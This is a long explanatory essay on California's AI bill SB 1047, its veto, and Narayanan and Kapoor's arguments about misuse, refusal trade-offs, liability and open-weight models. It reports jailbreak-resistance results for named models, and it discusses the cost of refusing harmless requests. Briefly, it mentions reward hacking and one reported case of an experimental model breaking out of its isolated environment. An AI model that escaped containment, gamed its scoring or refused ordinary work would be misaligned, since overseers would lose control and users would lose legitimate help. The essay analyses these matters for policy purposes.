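# Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and California's SB 1047

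## The bill, its veto and what the two researchers said about it

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill that would have required the developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Democratic state senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, whose full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill divided both the AI industry and AI researchers over whether a state should regulate AI models or the uses people make of them, and over how much evidence of danger a state needs before it acts.

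Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had been writing about both questions. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor was a doctoral candidate and a researcher at the center in September 2024, when Hendrix (2024) interviewed them for *AI Snake Oil*, a piece about their new book of the same name. By "AI snake oil" they mean AI that does not and cannot do what its sellers promise, and their examples include many of the tools that companies buy to screen job applicants. They also wrote a newsletter called AI Snake Oil, since renamed AI as Normal Technology. Narayanan told Hendrix, while discussing rules for social media, that the two were "definitely not anti-regulation," and described himself as a techno-optimist.

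### What the bill required

Developers train an AI model by using computers to adjust its numerical parameters, called weights, over an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a "covered model," one whose training both took more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. If a dollar bought more than 10^18 operations, a developer could pass the first limit without passing the second, and so fall outside the bill. A large enough round of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, could also create a covered model.

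SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to revise the operations threshold by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The agency could not have changed the $100 million floor, which would have been adjusted only for inflation.

The purpose of the bill was to prevent "critical harm." The term covered four kinds of event, provided that a covered model or a copy derived from it had caused or "materially enabled" them:

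- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
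- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The legislature did not define "mass casualties." It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially add to what that software could do.

The bill's central duty was to take reasonable care that a covered model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law, and here it meant roughly the care that a sensible developer would take against that risk. A court would have considered four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the plans of others who built similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

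Before a developer began training a model, the bill required it to secure the model against theft and tampering and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown." A full shutdown meant halting the model's training and every copy under the developer's control, with due regard for any critical infrastructure that depended on them. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its protections, a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. It then had to follow the protocol as written, review it every year and publish it, with redactions for such things as trade secrets and public safety.

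Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill did not prescribe particular tests or safeguards, so each developer would have chosen its own and been accountable for that choice.

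From 2026, an independent auditor would have examined each developer's compliance once a year. The bill would also have required a senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance and given the developer 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The attorney general could have sued over violations, seeking penalties, damages and court orders. Where a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training a covered model, and laid plans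 for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

### From introduction to passage

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The version that senators considered at a hearing on April 2 would have established a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The full Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists later amended versions from June 5, June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22.

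The August amendments changed the most. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi, attributes many of them to Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Earlier versions required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments replaced this with a requirement to take reasonable care. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that opponents did not always acknowledge this change when they described the bill.

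Some supporters thought the bill had conceded too much. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, wrote that last-minute negotiations had badly weakened it. He quoted the ethicist Carissa Véliz's summary of what had been removed: the new state agency, the certification of safety tests under penalty of perjury, and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The summary overstates the last change. Under the enrolled text, the attorney general could still have sought a court order over a violation that had harmed nobody, and a financial penalty where the violation posed an imminent threat. The text also kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, within the existing Government Operations Agency, to approve the agency's regulations and guidance.

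The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed by 30 to 9 the next day, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The legislature sent it to Newsom on September 9. By then the lobbying was so heavy that Newsom said the bill "had created its own weather system," according to Communications of the ACM's *California’s AI Act Vetoed*.

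The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk, and Anthropic gave it qualified approval after the amendments, according to Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In July, Fortune (2024) counted the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator and the researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the bill's critics.

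### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) first objected to the bill's thresholds. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that it might also curtail useful innovation. He was right about the bill's scope. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the operations threshold, but the law still would not have covered a model that cost less than $100 million to train, however dangerous, unless it came from costly fine-tuning of a covered model.

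He next objected that the bill applied regardless of whether people deployed a model in a high-risk environment, relied on it for critical decisions or fed it sensitive data. It imposed "stringent standards to even the most basic functions," he wrote, so long as a large system performed them. This accurately describes which models the bill covered, because the definition depended only on training, but it is a less fair description of the duties, which concerned only critical harms. SB 1047 did not require developers to take care to prevent a biased hiring decision or a wrong medical answer that fell short of catastrophe.

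Newsom also argued that regulation should be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and he did not think that SB 1047 was. He pointed to guidance on national security risks that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing, his agencies' studies of threats to California's infrastructure, and more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

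Finally, Newsom doubted that the bill could keep pace with a technology he called "still in its infancy." The bill was more adaptable than he suggested, since it required the state to revise the operations threshold and issue new guidance every year.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, said that developers must adopt safety protocols, and accepted that the state might have to legislate alone if Congress did not act. He did not mention developers' liability for what other people do with their models, though it had taken up much of the summer's debate. The closest he came was a call for "severe consequences for bad actors." He also did not mention open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and then run or alter outside the developer's control. These had been another major subject of the debate,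 and opponents had pressed it hard. The signatories of an *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto warned that the bill would stifle open-source AI.

Wiener complained in a statement from his office that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms are compatible if Newsom wanted a law based on the risks of how a system is used, which would cover some small systems and exempt some large ones. Fortune (2024) reported on the day of the veto that Newsom had asked a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against the bill, to propose new guardrails.

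### What Narayanan and Kapoor wrote and signed

Narayanan and Kapoor took positions on AI regulation well before Wiener introduced his bill. *AI policy*, an index of posts from their newsletter, lists ten pieces from March 2023 to July 2024. In June 2023, they argued against licensing as a response to AI risks and called on generative AI companies to publish transparency reports. None of the ten titles includes SB 1047.

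Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) came out in March 2024, about a month after the bill was introduced. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), a Harvard research center with which Narayanan was affiliated, publicized it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends largely on the setting in which people use a model, and they are mainly concerned with misuse, meaning harm done by people who use a model for bad ends. They do not name the bill, but they remark that policymakers looking for a computing threshold had settled on 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily." SB 1047 used that figure, but President Biden's executive order on AI had already used it in October 2023, so the remark may not be about California.

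Narayanan and Kapoor published their next essay on the subject, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, on July 26, 2024, after the Senate first passed the bill and before the August amendments. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. They again did not name SB 1047.

Narayanan, but not Kapoor, was one of 17 authors of a joint letter dated September 24, five days before the veto. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) asked for a high standard of evidence before lawmakers commit themselves to far-reaching AI policy. It mentions "California's SB-1047" once, as a debate that had exposed how little researchers and policymakers agreed about the evidence. It did not ask Newsom to sign or veto the bill, although some of the 17 had taken sides elsewhere. They included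 Li, as well as Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, whose name comes first under the *Open Letter* for a veto. Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor is among that letter's 228 listed signatories. In July 2025 Narayanan, again without Kapoor, co-authored a paper on the same theme in the journal *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025).

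The interview with Hendrix appeared on the day of the veto. It covers content moderation, AI policy in Washington and AI companies' responsibility for deepfakes, but nobody mentions SB 1047. Neither man is known to have told Newsom what to do with the bill in any other interview, talk or post on X. The predictions of other opponents, for instance that it would kill open-source AI or drive start-ups out of California, are therefore not evidence of what Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

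They wrote about the fight directly only afterward, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in 2025. They reject nonproliferation, their word for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, and prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and limit harm whatever its source. They mention California's bill twice. They first observe that people skeptical of catastrophic AI risk came together as a camp in 2024, especially during the debate over the bill. Later they write that some opponents were self-interested companies, but others were "scholars and advocates for progress." In their experience, many in the latter group felt that the government was exceeding its legitimate authority, because its justifications were unconvincing to anyone who did not already accept "the bill's unstated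 premises."

This is hard to read as neutral, even though it literally reports only what other people felt. Narayanan and Kapoor use the episode to support their own principle that a state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and writers who thought Wiener had made his case would not have called his premises unstated. Yet in the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend whistleblower protections, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI systems and compulsory reporting of adverse events, and SB 1047 contained a version of each.

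## Whether safety is a property of a model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute what they see as an unstated assumption among most AI researchers, that a developer can determine whether a model is safe by examining the model alone. They argue that, with a few exceptions, a safety question is meaningful only if it specifies where and how people will use the model. They therefore expect little from efforts to secure safety in the model alone, including the search for a computing threshold.

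### The argument and its examples

The essay's argument about misuse has four steps:

1. Whether a model's output does harm usually depends on what somebody does with it.
2. The model lacks information about that use, and a malicious user can withhold it.
3. A model can therefore block the harmful use only by also refusing harmless requests that look the same, which usually costs too much.
4. Defenses against misuse must therefore sit mainly outside the model.

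Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker emails someone a malicious link or attachment under a false pretext. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that large language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person from public information. Such an email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link, and a real colleague could send the same words. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker need not show the model. To be certain that its model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all, and marketers, among others, would lose a useful tool. An email provider is better placed to stop phishing because it handles the link itself. Providers have scanned messages and blocked known malicious addresses for a couple of decades, and those defenses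 work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the text.

This problem differs from jailbreaking, which is tricking a model into answering requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may eventually fix jailbreaks. The phisher does not need a jailbreak, because the request breaks no rule.

They make the same argument about biological weapons. They argue that information about making pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, keeping cultures alive without infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. A model might help with that work, but most of the questions would be ordinary ones about synthetic biology, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. On disinformation, they cite research in which true but misleading content on social media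 did 50 times as much as false content to increase vaccine hesitancy. A propagandist could ask a scrupulously honest model to summarize real news stories and then add the misleading context separately.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument. Some material, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used, and they call it important to train models to refuse requests for it. They make a similar exception for copyrighted text that a model has memorized. They think their reasoning also applies, "though less strongly," to bias, reward hacking (when a model exploits flaws in how its performance is scored) and many accidents, but they don't work through those cases. They leave aside overreliance on faulty legal or medical advice, where they agree that studying models makes sense. They also deny that testing models or training them to refuse requests is useless.

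The first of four recommendations is to put most defenses where attackers use a model's output, such as inboxes and social media sites. The second is to judge a model by the risk it adds beyond what existing tools allow, which matters most for open-weight models.

The other two concern red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Since people can misuse any model, Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams to find out what the best models let attackers do that they couldn't do before, early enough for others to prepare. One example they give is a system that automates a whole cyberattack, from gathering personal information to hiding the traces. They also want outsiders to lead the work, because developers have a reason not to search thoroughly. A developer can correct a model that it catches producing dangerous text, but if it builds a powerful hacking system around the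 model, it may discover a danger that it cannot remove and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

### Ng's motor and the campaign against the bill

Andrew Ng brought the argument into the debate over SB 1047. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter to readers after the Senate vote of May 2024, Ng credits Narayanan and Kapoor with arguing that safety is a property of applications, not of technologies or models. Ng compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argues that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close or make motors too small to be useful. Ng wanted lawmakers to regulate the blender and the bomb rather than the motor.

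Ng's version is broader than the original and omits its exceptions. Ng supports the claim partly with jailbreaks and the ease of removing safeguards from open-weight models, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor based their case on misuse that requires neither. Ng's letter also objected to the bill's definition of a model's "hazardous capability," which was later dropped. Ng warned that no developer could ensure that nobody would use a model to cause harm on the scale the bill described. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed replacing the term throughout with the risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Ng's objection to regulating models at all still applies after this change and the later move to a reasonable care standard, but the warning about an impossible guarantee does not.

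Safety engineers have faced the motor problem in practice. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a type of flat electric motor. A carmaker might fit one to an axle or one to each wheel. Car safety standards allow engineers to analyze such a part without knowing its final use. One of the three advised on this case, and they found the approach difficult because the analysts had to consider every possible arrangement. On the whole, this supports Ng's view, as does their observation that the same humanoid robot needs different controls in a care home and in a factory.

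But McDermid and colleagues describe a category of failure that fits the analogy less well. Aircraft designers give special treatment to a few failures with far-reaching consequences, such as an engine that bursts and cuts power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. These are called "particular risks," and McDermid and colleagues suggest that the dangerous capabilities on AI developers' watch lists, including help with biological weapons and automated cyberattacks, are best thought of in the same way. An engineer can accept that safety depends on context and still single out a component because of the damage it could do.

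### O'Keefe's reply and the cost of refusing

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to the essay on May 2, 2024, in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe thinks Narayanan and Kapoor make several important points and some incorrect ones. In O'Keefe's view, it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the surrounding system or the setting in which people use it. Finding the best place takes skill, and O'Keefe considers blanket statements that exclude either kind of intervention unhelpful.

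This criticism is right about the essay's title but weaker against the essay itself, in which Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and recommend some refusal training. People still disagree about how common the exceptions are and whether they include the catastrophes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to the rule. They corrected it after a reader pointed out that these images are an instance of the rule, because a model cannot determine whether the subject has consented. They added that many developers reasonably refuse to generate any nudes, since users lose much less from that than they would from a refusal to write any emails. So even when a model lacks context, whether it should refuse depends on how much would be lost by refusing.

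Narayanan and Kapoor do not give a formula for this comparison, but it can be written as one. Suppose that a share *p* of one kind of request comes from malicious users. Refusing all such requests prevents an average harm *H* for each malicious request and loses an average benefit *B* for each honest one. Refusal is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. If one request in a million is malicious, *H* has to be at least about a million times *B*. A request for a phishing email will rarely meet that condition, partly because the attacker could write the email without help. A request for detailed help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people might easily meet it, if the help made a real difference to the attacker.

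In March 2024 there was good reason to doubt that a model would help someone carry out a biological attack. Narayanan and Kapoor criticized an OpenAI study of biological threats because it measured only how well people could find information, when an attacker would also need a laboratory, materials and equipment. Models have since become much more useful in the laboratory. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute, they now outperform PhD-level experts at writing experimental protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. An attacker would still need to obtain a pathogen, but these abilities weaken the claim that models can't help with the hard parts. They increase the benefits of models as well as the risks, since honest biologists get the same help.

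Developers also have options between answering a question and refusing it. They can train a model to explain a dangerous subject in general terms without the details someone would need to act, or keep some knowledge out of the model from the start. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat limits on a model's capabilities as a goal separate from training it to follow human preferences. They sort the methods into three layers: the data used in training, the model's weights and internal representations, and the guardrails around a finished system. If a model never learned some piece of virology, withholding it does not depend on working out why a user is asking. Legitimate virologists still lose the model's help, but the developer can confine that loss to a narrow subject instead of all of bioengineering.

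The claim that the model lacks context is strongest for a single request. A more intelligent model would have the same problem, since a human copywriter asked for the same email would not know its purpose either. But developers have more information than their models. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an investigator can review hundreds of queries from one account, perhaps after an attack has revealed their purpose. A developer can also check a customer's identity or employer, which is harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt. These measures operate outside the model, as the essay recommends, but the developer carries them out.

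### The argument against the bill's text

Some evidence suggests that SB 1047 depended on the assumption that Narayanan and Kapoor criticize. Training alone determined which models the bill covered, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that it was "predicated on the notion" that advanced models are inherently risky above a certain amount of computing power. An early version would also have exempted developers who could show, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capability. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that this required developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The committee had the exemption removed in June.

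The duties in the final text fit the assumption less well. The California Legislature called for a testing procedure that "takes safeguards into account as appropriate," and for "appropriate safeguards" before release, but did not require the safeguards to be part of the model. A developer could have relied on filters, account monitoring or identity checks. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care that others could trace a model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model. That would have helped with the after-the-fact detection that Narayanan and Kapoor favor.

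Narayanan and Kapoor's three examples also do not describe what the bill regulated. An ordinary phishing email would have fallen far below its threshold for harm. Even when used in an attack on critical infrastructure, a polite message about a deadline does not conduct the attack or give precise instructions for it. The bill did not list disinformation as a critical harm, although its clause on other grave harms might have covered an extreme case. The biological example begins with information already on the internet, and the bill excluded harm from such information.

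Wiener described the bill's central duty in a letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Developers must test their largest models for the capability to cause catastrophic harm and, if they find it, take reasonable steps to mitigate it. This requires only that testers can detect dangerous capabilities in a model and that its developer can usefully respond. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the first point when they ask red teams for early warning. On the second, they would expect the developer's measures to accomplish less than defenses elsewhere. That is a stronger argument for doing more than SB 1047 required than for dropping the requirement on developers.

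The bill also covered harm from a model's own conduct with limited human oversight. The essay's argument applies much less to this kind of harm, because no malicious user is hiding a purpose from the model. Context still matters, since a model without access to outside systems can do less damage. But the setting may be the developer's own laboratory, where no email filter or downstream regulator would intervene. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, mentioned one developer's disclosure that an experimental model had broken out of its isolated environment.

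The bill's pre-release tests and independent auditors partly resembled what Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for, but developers would have run the tests themselves, while the auditors checked compliance with the law. A developer would still have had a reason not to investigate too thoroughly, since finding an unreasonable risk would have blocked the release. To address this, the bill made the rigor of the investigation one factor in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Outside testing has grown since then, but according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, developers in 2026 still measured safety privately, against their own standards.

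### How well developers' safeguards now work

When the essay appeared, researchers could jailbreak every leading model with modest effort. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, has worked for a decade on making AI systems withstand attack and was fairly pessimistic about defenses against misuse until recently. FAR.AI's results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) are more encouraging, at least for some developers.

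FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, using automated combinations of known techniques. It looked for "universal" jailbreaks, meaning attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking, and estimated what an attacker would spend to find one. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 per model. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by its method would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI tested only a selection of attacks and assumed a low-effort attacker. An expert could find about ten times as many jailbreaks for some models.

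These results count against the view that developers can do little about misuse, and in favor of a reasonable care standard. The bill provided for courts to compare developers' safety plans, and a court could have used such findings, since FAR.AI attributes the weaker models' failures to known kinds of attack that other developers already defend against. But the safeguards include filters on a model's inputs and outputs and monitoring of its reasoning, as well as training to refuse. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from outside the model, where Narayanan and Kapoor said defenses belonged.

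The test also does not affect their main argument, because FAR.AI measured whether models would answer recognizably harmful requests, and the phisher's request is not recognizably harmful. Reports suggest that much actual misuse is of this ordinary kind. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, which summarizes the companies' own threat reports, OpenAI has disrupted more than 40 criminal networks since February 2024 and found that they "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster." Those figures exclude anyone OpenAI did not catch, but they show that a developer has found misuse by watching accounts.

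### Newsom's objection about deployment

Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored where people deploy a system sounds much like the essay's argument. In both, a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. But the contexts differ. A hospital or bank that uses AI for the critical decisions that concerned Newsom generally knows it is doing so, and a regulator can give it duties. A phisher or bioterrorist hides the use and may need only a general-purpose chatbot, so a law limited to openly high-risk deployments would miss them both.

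Narayanan and Kapoor propose for such cases that anyone who hosts a model be held to certain standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That duty would apply to a chatbot that mostly drafts emails and summarizes news, so their proposal would be open to Newsom's objection that SB 1047 burdened even the most basic functions of a large system.

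## Developer liability and open-weight models

Narayanan and Kapoor propose the monitoring duty as an easy first step toward the much harder question of who should be liable when somebody misuses a model. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for some of the harm from misuse. This mattered most for open-weight models, because developers can't withdraw a model's weights or see how people use them after publishing them.

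### Who should pay for misuse

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that developers have a moral obligation to bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the good ones. They see no legal tool that would make developers pay it, and they call closing this gap the great challenge of AI policy. They reason that if a developer could guarantee a model's safety, the developer would simply be liable when the guarantee failed and not otherwise. But because they think misuse has no technical fix, they find the question of responsibility "extremely messy." Defenses outside the model also impose a burden, much of it on the public. For instance, everyone has to judge online material differently now that any video might be fake.

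To support the monitoring duty, they cite the principle of the least-cost avoider, from the economic analysis of law. It places responsibility for a harm on whoever could prevent it most cheaply. Suppose a type of fraud costs its victims $10 million a year. A chatbot's host could stop it for $1 million by reviewing accounts, and banks could stop it for $4 million. If the law makes the host liable, the host has a reason to spend the $1 million, and society saves $9 million. If every way of preventing the fraud cost more than $10 million, it would be cheaper to let it happen and compensate the victims.

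The principle supports arguments both for and against holding developers of open-weight models liable. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot stop their misuse, so others are better placed to act. Before then, the developer can prevent all misuse of the weights by keeping them private, but the public loses whatever it would have gained from their release. Whether the developer is the least-cost avoider therefore depends on how much harm and how much good the release would add.

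Narayanan and Kapoor returned to liability in a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Following Marchant and Stevens, they argue that trying to settle risks in advance suits AI poorly because the risks are hard to identify before people use a system. Liability "fares better," they write, but the cause of a harm is often uncertain, and the fear of lawsuits can discourage development. SB 1047 combined both approaches by imposing duties before release and allowing lawsuits for damages afterward.

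### Measuring what an open release adds

Narayanan and Kapoor had already helped to design a method for estimating the harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the risk that open-weight models add beyond closed models or existing technology, such as web search. Narayanan was one of the 25 authors. Others worked at organizations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The method has six steps:

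1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open-weight models.
3. Establish what defenses already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defenses.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six by itself showed an increase in risk, but not that the studies were wrong. In its summary of the paper, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) singles out an MIT study as a "cautionary tale" about assessing open models without comparing them to anything else.

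They then assessed two threats themselves and reached opposite conclusions. One was the automated search for flaws in software. Attackers have long had tools for this, but defenders can use the same tools to find and repair the flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had automated the search with an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model could not easily recognize the misuse either, because honest security workers make the same requests. They judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improved models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

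The other threat was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had been able to make these with Photoshop for years, and users of an earlier Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. But people can fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, and someone with no expertise can then use the result. Users can also remove the model's guardrails and run it on a laptop or phone. Victims had already come forward, and defending against the images looked difficult. Kapoor and colleagues found the marginal risk considerable. They still thought it infeasible to stop general image models from spreading, and preferred to crack down on versions built to make such images and on the images themselves.

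The method is not enough on its own to decide whether a developer should release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of. They also set aside scenarios in which AI takes over. These limits matter for SB 1047, which concerned future models and covered harm from a model's own conduct.

Their advice to policymakers is more relevant to the dispute over the bill. They write that making developers responsible for downstream use is "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible, for open developers," who can do little to monitor or prohibit it. They were discussing federal and international proposals on liability and watermarking, and wanted lawmakers to have sufficient justification before imposing heavy burdens on open developers.

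### The case against nonproliferation

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor extend their argument to any policy meant to keep powerful AI in few hands. Their examples include export controls, licenses to build or distribute powerful models, bans on open weights, and restrictions on fine-tuning.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect such policies to fail. Many organizations already share their code, data and training methods, and a government or well-funded company can afford to train a leading model. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that enforcement would become increasingly draconian, because officials would have to watch more computers as better algorithms and cheaper hardware reduce the cost of training.

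Narayanan and Kapoor also think the policies would do harm if they succeeded. If many applications relied on the same few models, an attacker could exploit one flaw in all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that had relied on restriction would be poorly prepared if a model's weights leaked. Fewer outside researchers could study the best models closely, and defenders could lose useful tools. Google, for instance, has used language models to find bugs in open-source software. To prevent bioterrorism, they prefer to restrict dangerous materials and equipment, which also hinders attackers who do not use AI.

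Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, and that open releases might make one harder to control. They therefore recommend promoting open models "cautiously" and being ready to change course.

The argument applies only partly to SB 1047. The bill required no license, did not ban open weights and left people free to fine-tune. Its $100 million training-cost threshold would also have excluded more models as training became cheaper, so California would not have had to police ever more computers. But if a court had decided that no reasonable developer would publish the weights of a certain model, the bill would have effectively banned their release.

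### What the bill said about altered models

Under the final text of SB 1047, a person who fine-tuned a covered model became a developer, with all the duties that entailed, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A fine-tuner who did not meet both thresholds had none of those duties.

The original developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives," which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The clause on fine-tuned copies appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it includes a copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but stayed at or below the operations threshold, which excludes cheap alterations. The original developer might still have been responsible for harm from those, because critical harm included harm that the original model had "materially enabled." The developer's testing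 also had to address later modifications, which the bill expressly defined to include removing safeguards.

Earlier wording left it unclear whether the shutdown requirement covered copies outside the developer's control. According to Brookings, a June amendment limited the requirement to derivatives that the developer controlled, but still applied it to "a covered model" without qualification. A critic could reasonably read that phrase as including a model whose weights were already public. The final amendments applied the same limit to covered models, since developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

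The bill's exclusion for publicly available information was close to a marginal-risk test. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which supporters of the bill produced, interprets the exclusion to mean that the bill "only includes marginal risks." An earlier version of the bill had a more explicit test. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it defined a hazardous capability as one that could enable a harm in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model.

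The final exclusion was narrower than the test that Kapoor and colleagues proposed. It concerned information, not a model's ability to carry out an attack, and it did not count information available only from other covered models. The developer of an open-weight model could not claim the exclusion by showing that a rival's closed model already gave the same dangerous instructions. The developer could still argue that the attacker would have caused the harm anyway, and supporters wrote in their summary that they expected judges to consider this.

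### One attack, three sets of costs

Suppose a company spends $150 million on the computing power to train a model, uses more than 10^26 operations, and publishes the weights. A stranger fine-tunes a copy and uses it to attack an electricity grid, causing $600 million in damage. This is a critical harm under SB 1047 if the model carried out the attack, or gave precise instructions for it that an ordinary person could not reasonably have found elsewhere. Under existing law, prosecutors can charge the stranger and victims can sue regardless of how much the fine-tuning cost, but that cost affects who else is responsible under SB 1047.

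If the alteration cost $2 million, the stranger is not a developer under the bill. The company may be liable, but only if it broke its own duties, for example by failing to test whether cheap fine-tuning would remove the model's safeguards. The attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation, along with damages, which could be much larger. The company could cite the literal wording about fine-tuned copies in its defense, but evidence of reasonable care would be a better defense, because a company that took reasonable care would owe nothing under the bill, even after an attack that caused $600 million in damage.

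A $12 million alteration would reach 3 × 10^25 operations only if each dollar bought at least 2.5 × 10^18 of them. In July 2024, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, so $12 million bought only about 1.2 × 10^25. At that price, the stranger would not have become a developer, and the altered copy would have been a derivative of the company's model even on a literal reading.

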